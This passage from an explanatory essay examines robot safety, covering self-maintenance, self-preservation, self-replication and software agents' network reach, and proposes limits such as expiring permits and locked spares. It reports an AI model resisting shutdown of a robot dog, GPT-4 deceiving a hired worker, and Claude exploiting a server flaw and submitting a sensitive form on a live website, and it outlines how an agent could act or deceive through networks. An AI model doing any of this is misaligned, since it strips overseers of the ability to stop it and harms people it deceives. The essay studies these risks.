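In the paper's example, a ground robot in a crowded plaza could stop and wait for a clear path, whereas a drone needs somewhere to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone. This distinction works for wheeled robots, but a walking robot with a failing motor is closer to the drone, since it may have only seconds to choose where to fall.

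Starship's account of Tallinn roughly matches the third step in practice. However, the city's transport company warned that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting the legal duties of those involved may be an offence. A robot blocking a crossing ought to move, but police and injured people need to be able to find it afterwards. Vermeer and colleagues also propose a status beacon, which would help by broadcasting a robot's location and condition to those nearby.

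### When the sensors or software have failed

Most of these limits depend on the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem. A robot with a failed camera can't reliably avoid people, even if avoiding them is its top priority. An intruder who controls the software may be able to delete the map boundary.

The Tallinn case is harder still because perhaps nothing had broken. The Machine Record reports that Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. If that is right, the robot's software had no fault to detect, so nothing would have triggered a shutdown. Every robot with the same software might have made the same mistake at that junction.

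Hardware can also produce errors that look like valid output. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* describes an experiment in which researchers fired neutrons at a small AI chip to imitate the long-term effects of cosmic radiation. The chip's error rate was up to 18 times what international reliability standards allow, and some of the errors were wrong speeds or positions. A robot that has the wrong position can't reliably stay inside a map boundary.

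Engineers usually give the safety function its own sensors and processor, so that one failure can't disable both the robot's decision-making and the limit on it. Machinery standards grade such functions by how often they fail dangerously. Level c allows roughly one to three dangerous failures per million hours, and level e, the strictest, allows fewer than one per ten million hours. Universal Robots argues that humanoids need at least level c in controlled settings where injuries would be minor, and level e in complex settings where injuries could be severe.

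The gap matters when many robots are deployed. China aims to be able to deploy on the order of 10,000 humanoids, according to Xinhua. If 10,000 humanoids each ran for 2,000 hours a year, a level c balance function would fail dangerously 20 to 60 times a year across the fleet, and a level e function fewer than twice. Universal Robots doubts that many humanoid makers, if any, can make credible claims about their robots' stability. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the makers could respond by publishing their failure rates.

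These grades cover failures of the safety function, so they would not reveal that a working camera could mistake an advertisement for a green light. A second sensor of a different kind, such as one that detects the approaching bus, might catch that mistake.

The objection applies much less to limits that need no sensing. Gearing can keep a robot at walking pace whatever its software commands, and a gate or a row of bollards works even if the robot has been hijacked. Small wheels that can't climb a kerb would keep a delivery robot out of the road in most places. They would also stop it crossing to the customer's side of the street, so a company that wants to deliver there has to rely on the software.

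## Self-maintenance: running without human help

A mobile robot can go only as far as its battery takes it, and most batteries run out within hours. Self-maintenance is a machine's ability to get energy, diagnose its own faults, and repair or replace its parts without human help. A machine may have some of these abilities without the others. A robot vacuum that drives back to its dock recharges itself, and it may report a jammed brush, but its owner has to clear the jam.

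A machine could maintain itself for years without self-preservation or self-replication. Self-preservation means acting to avoid damage or shutdown, as when a delivery robot speeds away from a thief. Self-replication means making a working copy of oneself, as when a robot arm builds a second arm that can build a third.

### The case for keeping robots dependent

The safety argument for dependence has four steps:

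1. Every robot needs energy and, sooner or later, spare parts and technicians.
2. If people supply these, they can withhold them from a robot that is doing harm.
3. The harm then lasts no longer than the current charge or, at worst, until the next breakdown.
4. Self-maintenance removes that limit, so the harm can last longer.

Duration, one of the four quantities, is either how long people take to stop the robot or how long it can run, whichever is shorter. Suppose a humanoid does 50 points of harm an hour. If nobody can get near it and its battery lasts four hours, it does 200 points. If it can change its own batteries and the police need two days to corner it, it does 2,400. But if a worker presses the stop button after ten minutes, it does about 8 points whether or not it can change its batteries. Self-maintenance matters when the quicker ways of stopping a robot have failed, or when nobody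 knows that it needs stopping.

Most humanoid robots run for less than a day on one charge. The Chinese maker UBTECH defended a run time of two to four hours as typical of full-size models, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). One charge may still be long enough for a robot to do harm, since the kick that hit a boy in Xinjiang took less than a second. Limited battery life protects better against slow harms, such as spying, but many of the household robots best placed to spy already recharge themselves.

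The second step depends on people noticing something wrong. They will keep charging and repairing a hijacked robot that does its job well, as the owner of a robot with the Binghamton group's hidden triggers presumably would. But a technician may spot a strange part or an odd movement during a service visit, and self-maintenance eliminates those visits.

The fourth step claims too much for today's machines, because somebody can still cut the power at the charger.

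### Humanoids that change their own batteries

In July 2025 UBTECH announced the Walker S2, which it called the first humanoid able to change its own batteries. *Meet Walker S2* (Lin, 2025) reports that the swap takes three minutes and the robot stays on throughout. According to UBTECH, it has two batteries and can work on one. The Atlas humanoid runs for four hours in typical use and walks to a charging station to change its own batteries, which takes under three minutes, according to a Boston Dynamics (2026) specification sheet.

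Run times have since grown. The S1, from the Chinese company Galbot, works for up to eight hours and swaps its own battery, according to *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026). UBTECH's Walker S3, unveiled in November 2026, also works for up to eight hours, according to *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (TechNode, 2026). *Robot hình người Trung Quốc làm 8 tiếng, thay pin 30 giây* (VnExpress, 2026) reports that changing the Walker S3's battery takes 30 seconds.

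These figures come from the makers, who have so far advertised round-the-clock work over months more than they have demonstrated it. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as limited to pilots and concept tests.

People still have to install the charging station, keep it powered and do the repairs. Any of Atlas's limbs can be removed and reattached in under five minutes, but Boston Dynamics plans to train customers' maintenance teams to do this kind of work. A UBTECH press release, AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*, says the Walker S2 has "autonomous anomaly detection and handling". That could cover anything from a dropped box to a failing motor, and detecting a failing motor is much easier than replacing it.

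Cutting power to the charging station would stop an Atlas only once it ran out of charged batteries. If the robot had just left with full batteries and one full spare set remained on the rack, it could run for four hours, return for the spares and run for another four. Six spare sets would keep it going for a further 24 hours after the first four. Locking the rack would be more effective than cutting the power, because the robot would stop after the first four hours however many spares were left.

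Batteries also wear out. If a set lasts 1,000 charges, two sets would power an Atlas for 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, and then somebody would have to make new ones. Making them without people would take an entire industry. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) argues that an AI population able to survive and grow without people is plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra explains that this would include factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them. Today's humanoids can replace a battery but not an arm, so they are very far from that.

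### Robots that found their own energy

People can't stop a robot that feeds itself by switching off its charger. Researchers in Bristol, England, have worked on such robots since around 2000. Their first attempt, Slugbot, failed, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*. They then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode, producing a current.

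*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which carried eight microbial fuel cells, each containing sewage bacteria and one dead fly. The robot stored charge until it had enough to roll about 2 cm towards a light, take the temperature and transmit the reading. According to the paper's conclusion, it repeated this about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That would total roughly 25 metres, but the results section gives an average of 2 metres over 11 days, so the robot can't have kept up that pace. The flies held 701 joules of energy, of which the robot turned only 9.5 into useful output. People put the flies in and, for about the first five days, moistened the cells daily. The robot could not catch food or get rid of waste.

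EcoBot-III had 48 microbial fuel cells and could collect food and water and expel waste. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the robot ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help. A later review, *Microbial fuel cells*, calls it the first self-sustainable robot of this kind. That seems generous for a robot that ran for only a week, but it shows that a robot can supply its own energy and still need people to repair it.

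Flies are not a practical energy source for a humanoid robot. Each of EcoBot-II's cells produced about 20 microwatts, so a humanoid drawing 200 watts would need ten million of them. Sunlight is more realistic. Melhuish and colleagues count NASA's solar-powered Spirit rover as self-sustaining, and it worked on Mars for about six years without any physical repairs. A robot that gets its own energy can therefore run for a long time even if it can't repair itself.

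### Robot metabolism

The most ambitious work on self-repair comes from Columbia University. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, July 2025). They call this metabolism only if the robot grows without physical help, except from robots made of the same parts, and people supply only energy and more of those parts.

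A Truss Link is a 280-gram robotic bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end. A lone bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

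The team also tested whether the robots could recover from failures. Bars shut down and let go when their batteries run low, so that a dead one doesn't hold back the rest. One tetrahedron replaced its "dead" walking stick, rather than repairing it, by latching onto a fresh bar and dropping the old one. The new bar was in place within about six minutes. Robots that broke apart in a 30 cm fall sometimes put themselves back together, but several attempts failed.

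People did much of the work. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, and the team adjusted the obstacles over 37 attempts while the operator learned to fold the tetrahedron. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, the bars often formed flat shapes but never a tetrahedron. People also had to supply charged batteries and new bars, which cost over $200 each in materials.

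Wyder and colleagues want robots to become self-sufficient because they doubt that human engineers will be able to maintain the growing number of machines. Their concern is fair, and some self-maintenance makes robots safer. For example, a robot that detects a worn brake before it fails is less likely to hurt someone. Diagnosing faults mostly lowers the likelihood of harm, whereas unlimited energy and parts extend its duration, so a designer can reasonably want only the diagnosis.

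### Fleeing, hiding and playing dead

Some researchers want robots to protect themselves as animals do. In *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) point out that robots and their cargo are valuable and that people vandalise and steal them. They suggest that a delivery robot could flee, take refuge, play dead by shutting down for a while, or drop its parcel the way a lizard sheds its tail.

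A risk score triggers the response. It gives equal weight to four things: how fast a pursuer is closing in, how its sound is growing, how its speed is changing, and how far the robot's own battery has run down. As the score rises, the robot first speeds up, then zigzags, then heads for a hiding place. The team tested this in simulation, with a drone chasing a wheeled robot from 150 sets of starting positions. These are the results for a drone that never gave up:

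| Robot's responses | Reached its destination | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 11 |
| Speeding up only | 138 | 12 |
| Speeding up, zigzagging and hiding | 116 | 32 |

Fleeing usually left the robot further from the drone, but the robot delivered no more parcels than when it ignored the drone. Using the full set of responses was worse than ignoring the drone. The route to the hiding place sometimes led towards the drone, and the robot sometimes wavered between hiding and delivering.

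Better programming might fix that, but protecting a robot would still conflict with stopping it. A technician running to press the stop button also approaches fast and makes noise, and the score does not include who is approaching or whether the robot itself is the danger. Withholding power could make matters worse. With the team's weights, a battery more than 80% empty would make the robot speed up even with no pursuer, though the simulations were too short for this to happen.

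Chiu and colleagues chose responses that don't injure the pursuer. Even playing dead, which looks like the safest of them because a robot that has shut down isn't running away, could be dangerous if the robot starts up again while someone is leaning over it. Many of the American robot deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance. A stop command should therefore override every self-protective response, and the robot should stay off until a person restarts it.

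A robot can also resist being stopped without a built-in response of this kind. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an AI model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Such resistance makes a robot harder to switch off whatever the motive, and it need not mean that the model valued its survival. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply to Palisade's earlier software tests, traced the resistance there to unclear instructions, and clearer ones eliminated it. In the robot simulations, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

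### Limits on spares, charging and running time

Designers can let a robot do some of its own maintenance and still let people decide how long it runs, for example by keeping spare parts where only people can get them. The store has to withstand the robot, and Atlas can repeatedly lift 30 kg, so a light cupboard door would not be strong enough. Somebody also has to be on site when a part fails, even at night. A factory might let its robots change their batteries but lock up the spare motors and limbs, though a robot that rarely breaks down would still run for months before it stopped.

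If a robot needs authorisation to recharge, refusing it stops the robot within hours, when its battery runs out. The charging station releases a battery only after a person or a separate system approves it. The check belongs in the station or the battery, because an intruder who controls the robot could switch it off in the robot's software. However, if approval comes from a central server, an outage could leave every robot in the fleet with a flat battery. A robot with hands and an ordinary charging cable could also avoid the station by using a wall socket.

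Designers can also make a robot's permission to operate expire after, say, eight hours, so that the robot goes into a safe state unless somebody renews the permission. Unlike a stop command, this works even if an intruder has cut the connection, because the robot stops when no renewal arrives. The timer should be separate from the main computer so that hijacked software can't reset it. It should also give the robot enough warning before power is lost for a walking robot to sit down or a care robot to put down its patient.

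Shorter permits limit the harm more but cause more needless stops. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots works around the clock and one renewal in 10,000 fails by mistake. With eight-hour permits, the fleet has about one needless stop every three days. With one-hour permits, it has more than two a day, but a rogue robot runs for at most an hour after people stop renewing its permit.

Permit expiry still depends on someone noticing that a robot has gone wrong. If a server renews every permit automatically, or a supervisor approves a thousand with one click, a hijacked robot will get its renewal along with the rest. Requiring a technician to inspect each robot before renewal would restore the check that self-maintenance removes, but also much of the labour it saves.

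## Self-replication: machines that build machines

A self-replicating robot makes copies of itself that can also make copies, so the number of robots can keep growing. A robot that can only charge and repair itself does not add to that number.

A machine that builds other machines isn't necessarily self-replicating. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where about 100 staff would supervise robots making other robots. But a robot made there couldn't build another without the rest of the plant, the staff and the suppliers.

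### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, but there seemed to be a good argument that no machine could copy itself. A machine that builds another must contain a complete plan of it and the means to carry out the plan, so it ought to be more complicated than what it builds, as machine tools are.

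Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, resolves the conflict with an imaginary machine that floats among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It has four components:

- The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it. It uses up the description as it goes.
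- The copier takes one description and turns it into two identical ones.
- The controller switches the other components on in the right order.
- The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Here it describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

One round of copying goes like this:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one description into two.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows one of the descriptions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
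3. The controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine now has everything the old one started with, so it can repeat the process, but the old machine has given away its last description. Burks points out that if the copier makes three descriptions instead of two, both machines end up with one. The number of machines then doubles each round, instead of growing by one because only the newest machine can reproduce.

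The constructor builds what the description specifies, whereas the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The machine needs both. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that if the machine only built what the description specified, its offspring would have no description and could not reproduce until somebody supplied one. Adding instructions for building the description wouldn't help, because those instructions would also have to describe themselves, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) lists this infinite regress among the common arguments against self-replicating machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject by Taylor and Dorin, using the description in two ways avoids the regress. The copier can duplicate a description of itself without interpreting it.

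Living cells turned out to work in a similar way. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) compares the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to RNA polymerase, which transcribes genes. DNA polymerase seems a closer match for the copier, because it copies the genes that a cell passes on.

Von Neumann also allowed the machine to carry an extra device of any kind, provided that the description includes it. Every copy then has the device too, so a dangerous tool would multiply along with the machine. Random changes to the description can also pass to the copies. A change to the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the copies unable to reproduce, but a change to the extra device can persist through every later generation.

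### Closure

Von Neumann gave his machine finished parts and ignored energy, but a real machine needs a source of both. A self-replicating machine's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) include information among the things a machine must supply for itself, since a factory that can make all its parts but needs instructions from a distant control room still depends on outsiders. They also ask separately whether the machine can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough.

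Full closure is possible in principle. Freitas and Merkle note that all the factories in the United States can together make more factories, though people run them. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to full closure for cars, taking in iron ore, coal and rubber and turning out finished vehicles. But it did not make more River Rouge complexes, which would have been far harder. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery emphasises that full closure also requires a factory to make all the tools that make its parts.

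Microchips show why the last few per cent of closure are so difficult. Making a few ounces of chips takes tons of equipment, so designers usually plan to bring them in from outside as "vitamin parts", named for the vitamin C that humans need but can't make themselves. Freitas and Merkle cite studies of manufacturing in space that expected 90% to 96% closure for certain products. At 96%, a space agency would have to launch only 4 tons of parts for every 100 tons of equipment. But the equipment probably wouldn't work without those parts, so whoever supplies them controls how much working equipment there is.

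### Twelve months of copying

If ten machines with full closure each make one copy a month, and every copy does the same, their number doubles monthly and reaches 40,960 (10 × 2¹²) after a year.

Now suppose each copy needs one controller that the machines can't make. Outsiders deliver 100 controllers a month, and nobody saves the unused ones.

| Month | Full closure | 100 imported controllers a month |
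|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 320 | 260 |
| 6 | 640 | 360 |
| 12 | 40,960 | 960 |

The shortage makes no difference for the first four months. In the fifth month, 160 machines could make 160 copies but have controllers for only 100, and from then on they add 100 a month. Incomplete closure therefore turns exponential growth into linear growth. Saving the spare controllers from the early months would bring the total to 1,210, but growth would still settle at 100 a month.

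Linear growth gives people more time to respond. If they notice a problem in month six and act in month twelve, machines with full closure will be 64 times as numerous, while those that depend on deliveries will be fewer than three times as numerous. Stopping the deliveries also ends the linear growth at once, but it doesn't stop the machines already running.

This assumes that deliveries stay at 100 a month. If the machines earn money and their owner doubles the order for controllers every month, growth can remain exponential even if closure does not rise.

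### Machines that researchers have built

No robot has come near full closure. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built several of the best-known self-replicating robots, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the environment. In a comparison adapted from *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), Cornell University's account of his early work, rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and "abysmally" in deep space.

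*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of cubes about 10 cm wide, which can swivel and hold one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes bent over and put one of its own cubes on the table. It then fetched more from "feeding stations" and placed them on top, while the half-built copy helped by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* gives the copying time as two and a half minutes. At that rate, one robot could in theory become 4,096 in half an hour, but somebody would have to supply 16,380 more cubes.

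Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found that clusters of frog cells can push loose cells together into new clusters that look and move like themselves. Nobody had altered the cells' genes or bred them to do this. An AI program then designed a better parent, shaped like Pac-Man, which produced descendants down to great-great-grandchildren, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. The design only postponed the point at which the clusters could no longer replicate, according to the 2021 paper's abstract.

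Evolving robots pass on their digital plans, either with random changes or mixed with another parent's plan. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) describe how these robots reproduce. A 3D printer makes body parts to the new plan, industrial arms attach stored components, and a computer loads the software. The parents don't build anything, and the facility that builds the offspring can't copy itself.

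Lipson's current group at Columbia University published the newest example in October 2026 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Budding*). They steered a five-module robot, the "seal", to five loose modules, which stuck to it magnetically one at a time. The new modules then folded into a second seal and broke away. A three-module robot did the same. The team reports one success with each body shape but hasn't tested whether a copy can make another copy, so the robots don't yet meet the full definition of self-replication.

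| System | What people supplied | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 2005 | Finished cubes containing motors, magnets and the copying program; power from the table | Stacked the cubes |
| Cell clusters, 2021 | Loose living cells in a dish | Pushed the cells together |
| Evolving robots, reviewed in 2021 | Processors, batteries, sensors, motors, printing material and the building facility | Provided the plans for their offspring |
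| Budding robots, 2026 | Finished modules containing motors, a battery and a controller; a human operator | Docked, folded and separated |

Von Neumann warned that anyone who chooses parts that are too large and capable defines the problem of self-replication away. NASA's example is a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. The cubes and the budding modules are less trivial, but what they do is still closer to inserting a fuse than to building a robot from raw metal. The cubes also didn't copy their own description, because each one came with the program already inside. The evolving robots do pass on a description, but they contain no constructor.

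### A factory on the Moon

The 1980 NASA study, published in 1982, went much further towards closure, but only as a design. It proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would grow and eventually build other factories. In the design Freitas and Zachary describe, paving robots would melt the soil into slabs with focused sunlight, and mining robots would dig up more soil. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements from this soil, a second would turn them into components, and a third would assemble the components into machines. The factory would expand outwards until it reached a size fixed in advance.

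Replication was attractive because the Moon is expensive to reach. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts the example of a study group that wanted a million tons of solar cells. A 100-ton factory that never copied itself would need 6,000 years to make them. If the factory and its copies each made one copy a year for ten years, the resulting 1,024 factories would finish the job in about six more.

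The copying time is an assumption, and it depends on closure. A lunar factory could in principle extract all 84 elements that industry commonly uses, but some are so scarce in lunar soil that each copy would then take between 100 and 1,000 years. The designers had to use fewer elements, import the scarce ones, or accept very slow growth.

The NASA team recommended starting with a small laboratory demonstration. More than four decades later, nobody has built the factory. The study's engineers found no principle that rules it out, but they did not show that it would work.

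### Joy's argument and the replies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, gave the best-known warning about machines that copy themselves. Joy was then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay covers robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology, which here means machines built molecule by molecule. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers will probably be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and from there it is "only a small step to a robot species" that makes evolved copies of itself.
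2. Copying turns a single failure into a growing one. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many".
3. Runaway copying on a computer network disables machines or services at worst. Runaway copying of robots or organisms could do great physical damage.
4. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information. The new technologies need only knowledge, so small groups or individuals could misuse them.
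5. Dangerous replicators might spread too fast for anyone to stop.

Joy concludes that people should give up developing technologies that are too dangerous. Brown and Duguid (2001) reply in *Don't Count Society Out* that people who look ahead in this way consider the technology but leave out everything around it.

They had grave doubts about the "small step" in the first premise. They also doubted that robots would become intelligent, arguing that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning and language. This second doubt is now hard to defend, since AI programs converse fluently and write software. Their doubt about the step is much stronger, because even after enormous advances in AI since 2001, the newest self-copying robots still need a person to steer them towards ready-made modules. A cleverer program could do the steering, but someone would still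 have to make the modules.

Brown and Duguid dispute the second premise, arguing that nothing replicates independently of its environment. They compare Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that the human population would be 256 times larger by 2000, when in fact it grew about sixfold. But a limit on growth may come too late to prevent harm. Their own example of an invasive seaweed, which escaped from aquariums and spread along the coasts of France and California, shows how far a replicator can spread where it has food and no predators. Joy's second premise holds only where the environment supplies what the copies need, as it does for many organisms but not yet for any robot.

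The third premise is out of date. The Bluetooth attack on Unitree's G1 spread from one humanoid to another, so a hostile program can now increase the number of dangerous robots by copying itself to existing robots, without building new ones.

Research on closure counts against the fourth premise, at least for robots. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Anyone who wants to build self-copying robots from scratch therefore needs something much like the large facilities that Joy thought unnecessary. Individuals can buy chips instead, but then they depend on a seller.

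Brown and Duguid answer the fifth premise by pointing out that people can change the environment a replicator depends on. Sanitary rules have slowed many diseases, and the internet spreads fixes for computer viruses as well as the viruses themselves. They quote Ralph Merkle, who has designed molecular machines, as saying that artificial replicators "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". Merkle had an interest in reassuring people, but the evidence so far supports him. Lipson's cubes stop working when they leave their powered table.

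They also warn that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm, as when Malthus's predictions helped justify cruel treatment of the poor. This is a fair point about Joy's remedy, but it isn't evidence about how likely the danger is.

### Runaway molecular replicators

Joy's fear of unstoppable spread comes largely from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s. Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build things from molecules, including more assemblers. In a passage Joy quotes, Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field call this the gray goo problem.

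The difficulty with chips would matter much less at the molecular scale. Freitas and Merkle discuss a Drexler design for a molecular arm with about 50 parts and 4 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds. A chip-making machine that produces one chip a minute needs about 24 days to make its own mass in chips. But the arm exists only as a design, and moving its own mass in atoms would be much easier than assembling them into a working copy. Brown and Duguid accept that simulations showed such devices were feasible in theory, but add that nobody had worked out in detail how to build them.

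Early supporters assumed that molecular manufacturing would need self-replication. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, called it a major requirement for high productivity. Chris Phoenix and Drexler later disagreed, arguing in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a "nanofactory" could do the same work with tiny machines fixed in place, which would not need to live off natural materials or copy themselves individually.

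This doesn't remove replication altogether, because a nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory. The number of factories could grow very quickly, as the paper's title acknowledges. But people would have to supply the materials and place the orders for this to happen, and single machines that leaked from such a factory would not start an outbreak.

A gray goo accident therefore looks unlikely, since nobody has a practical reason to build a machine that could cause one. Someone could still build one deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and offer little reward, but they still wanted it banned. They worried more about weapons that ordinary nanofactories could make in large numbers. Joy's concern applies most directly to engineered organisms, which already copy themselves from natural materials and need no breakthrough in manufacturing.

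### Limits on copying

A designer can prevent runaway copying by removing any one of the steps it requires. Researchers have proposed at least five such limits:

| Limit | Step it blocks |
|---|---|
| No copying from natural materials | Gathering materials and energy outside a supplied site |
| Instructions broadcast from outside | Giving the copy a description of its own |
| Dependence on a scarce part | Completing the copy |
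| One central place of reproduction | Building the copy anywhere else |
| No inherited variation | Passing a changed description to later copies |

The ban on natural materials is a central rule in the guidelines of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. A machine that depends on a purified feedstock or a powered floor can't multiply after it escapes. The rule is easy to follow in an ordinary factory, where suppliers deliver the materials anyway, but it would defeat the purpose of the lunar factory, which is meant to get its materials from the soil.

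Broadcast instructions would suit that factory better. The machine has a constructor but stores no description, so it builds only while a transmitter sends it instructions. Once the signal stops, neither the machine nor its copies can build anything. One option for the lunar factory was to have workers on Earth control it directly, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats as a partial forerunner of the broadcast approach. The drawback, as in any fleet that depends on one server, is that an intruder who takes over the transmitter controls every machine. The machines must also have too little memory to record the whole broadcast, because otherwise they could replay it later without the transmitter.

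A scarce part limits the rate of copying, as the 100 controllers did. Eiben and colleagues suggest controlling the supply of a part that every robot needs to function. Ordinary microchips would be a poor choice because shops sell them and other robots contain them. A controller that works only with a key from its maker would be harder to replace, and the maker could count the keys it had issued.

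Eiben and colleagues fear that even weak and unintelligent robots could use up space, energy and raw materials if there were enough of them, as locusts do with crops. Their main proposal is to have robots reproduce only in a single centre, or a few. A centre could cap the number built each day and test each robot before release. A "kill switch" could shut down all reproduction, but it would not stop the robots already outside. The centre would also be a tempting target, because whoever hijacked it would control a robot factory.

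They think evolving robots are very unlikely to escape these controls by finding a way to reproduce outside the centre, and more likely to escape them by no longer reporting what they do. As a remedy, they propose a compulsory data recorder, like an aircraft's black box. They also worry that people may grow fond of the robots and hesitate to use the switch.

A ban on inherited variation keeps the other limits in place from one generation to the next, though it doesn't itself block copying. For example, it stops a line of machines from gradually losing its dependence on a scarce part. Freitas and Merkle note that the description of a self-replicating system often takes fewer than a million bits. Suppose it takes a million and the copier gets one bit in a billion wrong. About one copy in a thousand would then contain an error, or 41 of the 40,950 copies in the twelve-month example. Most of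 these errors would have no effect or leave the machine unable to copy itself. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the whole description, would let a machine detect nearly all of them and stop before building a copy.

This limit can't apply to evolving robots, because they are designed to vary. Eiben and colleagues suggest inspecting each new digital plan before the centre builds the robot, and destroying any plan that fails a safety test.

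## Software agents: network reach and copying without a body

The self-copying robots built so far depend on people for their motors, magnets and chips. A software agent has no such parts because it consists of files, which computers routinely copy. It also has no body, so it can do harm only through its network reach, meaning the other systems and people it can affect through its connections.

### Whether an agent needs a body

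Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, gave a well-known version of the argument that a connection is enough. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently intelligent AI "won't stay confined to computers for long", because laboratories already make proteins to order from sequences that arrive by email. A fuller version of the argument has four steps:

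1. People have connected much of what matters to the internet, including bank accounts, shops, hospitals and power grids.
2. An agent can therefore act through websites and machines without hands of its own.
3. Where a task does need hands, the agent can pay somebody or deceive somebody. That person needn't know that the client is a program, or what the task is for.
4. So the lack of a body restricts an agent about as much as it restricts a company director who does everything by phone.

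Some evidence supports the third step. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a test in which the model, with researchers operating a hiring website for it, told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, review later experiments in which models persuaded people better than the baselines did. They rate this evidence as weak because cooperative volunteers may be easier to persuade than a suspicious bank clerk.

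Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the opposing case in *Thinkism* (2008), arguing that intelligence alone doesn't solve physical problems because experiments take time and materials however clever the experimenter is. Ajeya Cotra's work on self-sufficient AI supports this view, since today's AI would stop running without the people who operate the power stations and chip plants. An agent that relies on people to carry out its plan also gives each of them a chance to block it. For example, a laboratory may refuse an order, or a bank may freeze an account.

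Human attackers have already used network connections to disrupt hospital care and cut off electricity. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. In December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours.

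The London case shows that harm done through a network can be fatal. The Ukrainian case partly supports Kelly's view, because people on site ended the trouble by hand and the intruders, who had no physical presence there, couldn't stop them. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) considers a far more extreme outcome. An AI that threatened human survival would need control over important physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive people, both of which it could get through a network. But it would also need to keep running without human maintainers, which would require robots.

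The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions. The lack of a body limits how long an agent can keep doing harm much more than how severe the harm can be. An agent can do serious harm without a body, but to continue after others stop cooperating, it needs people or robots to do physical work for it.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an account of things Claude had done on live websites without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

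- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
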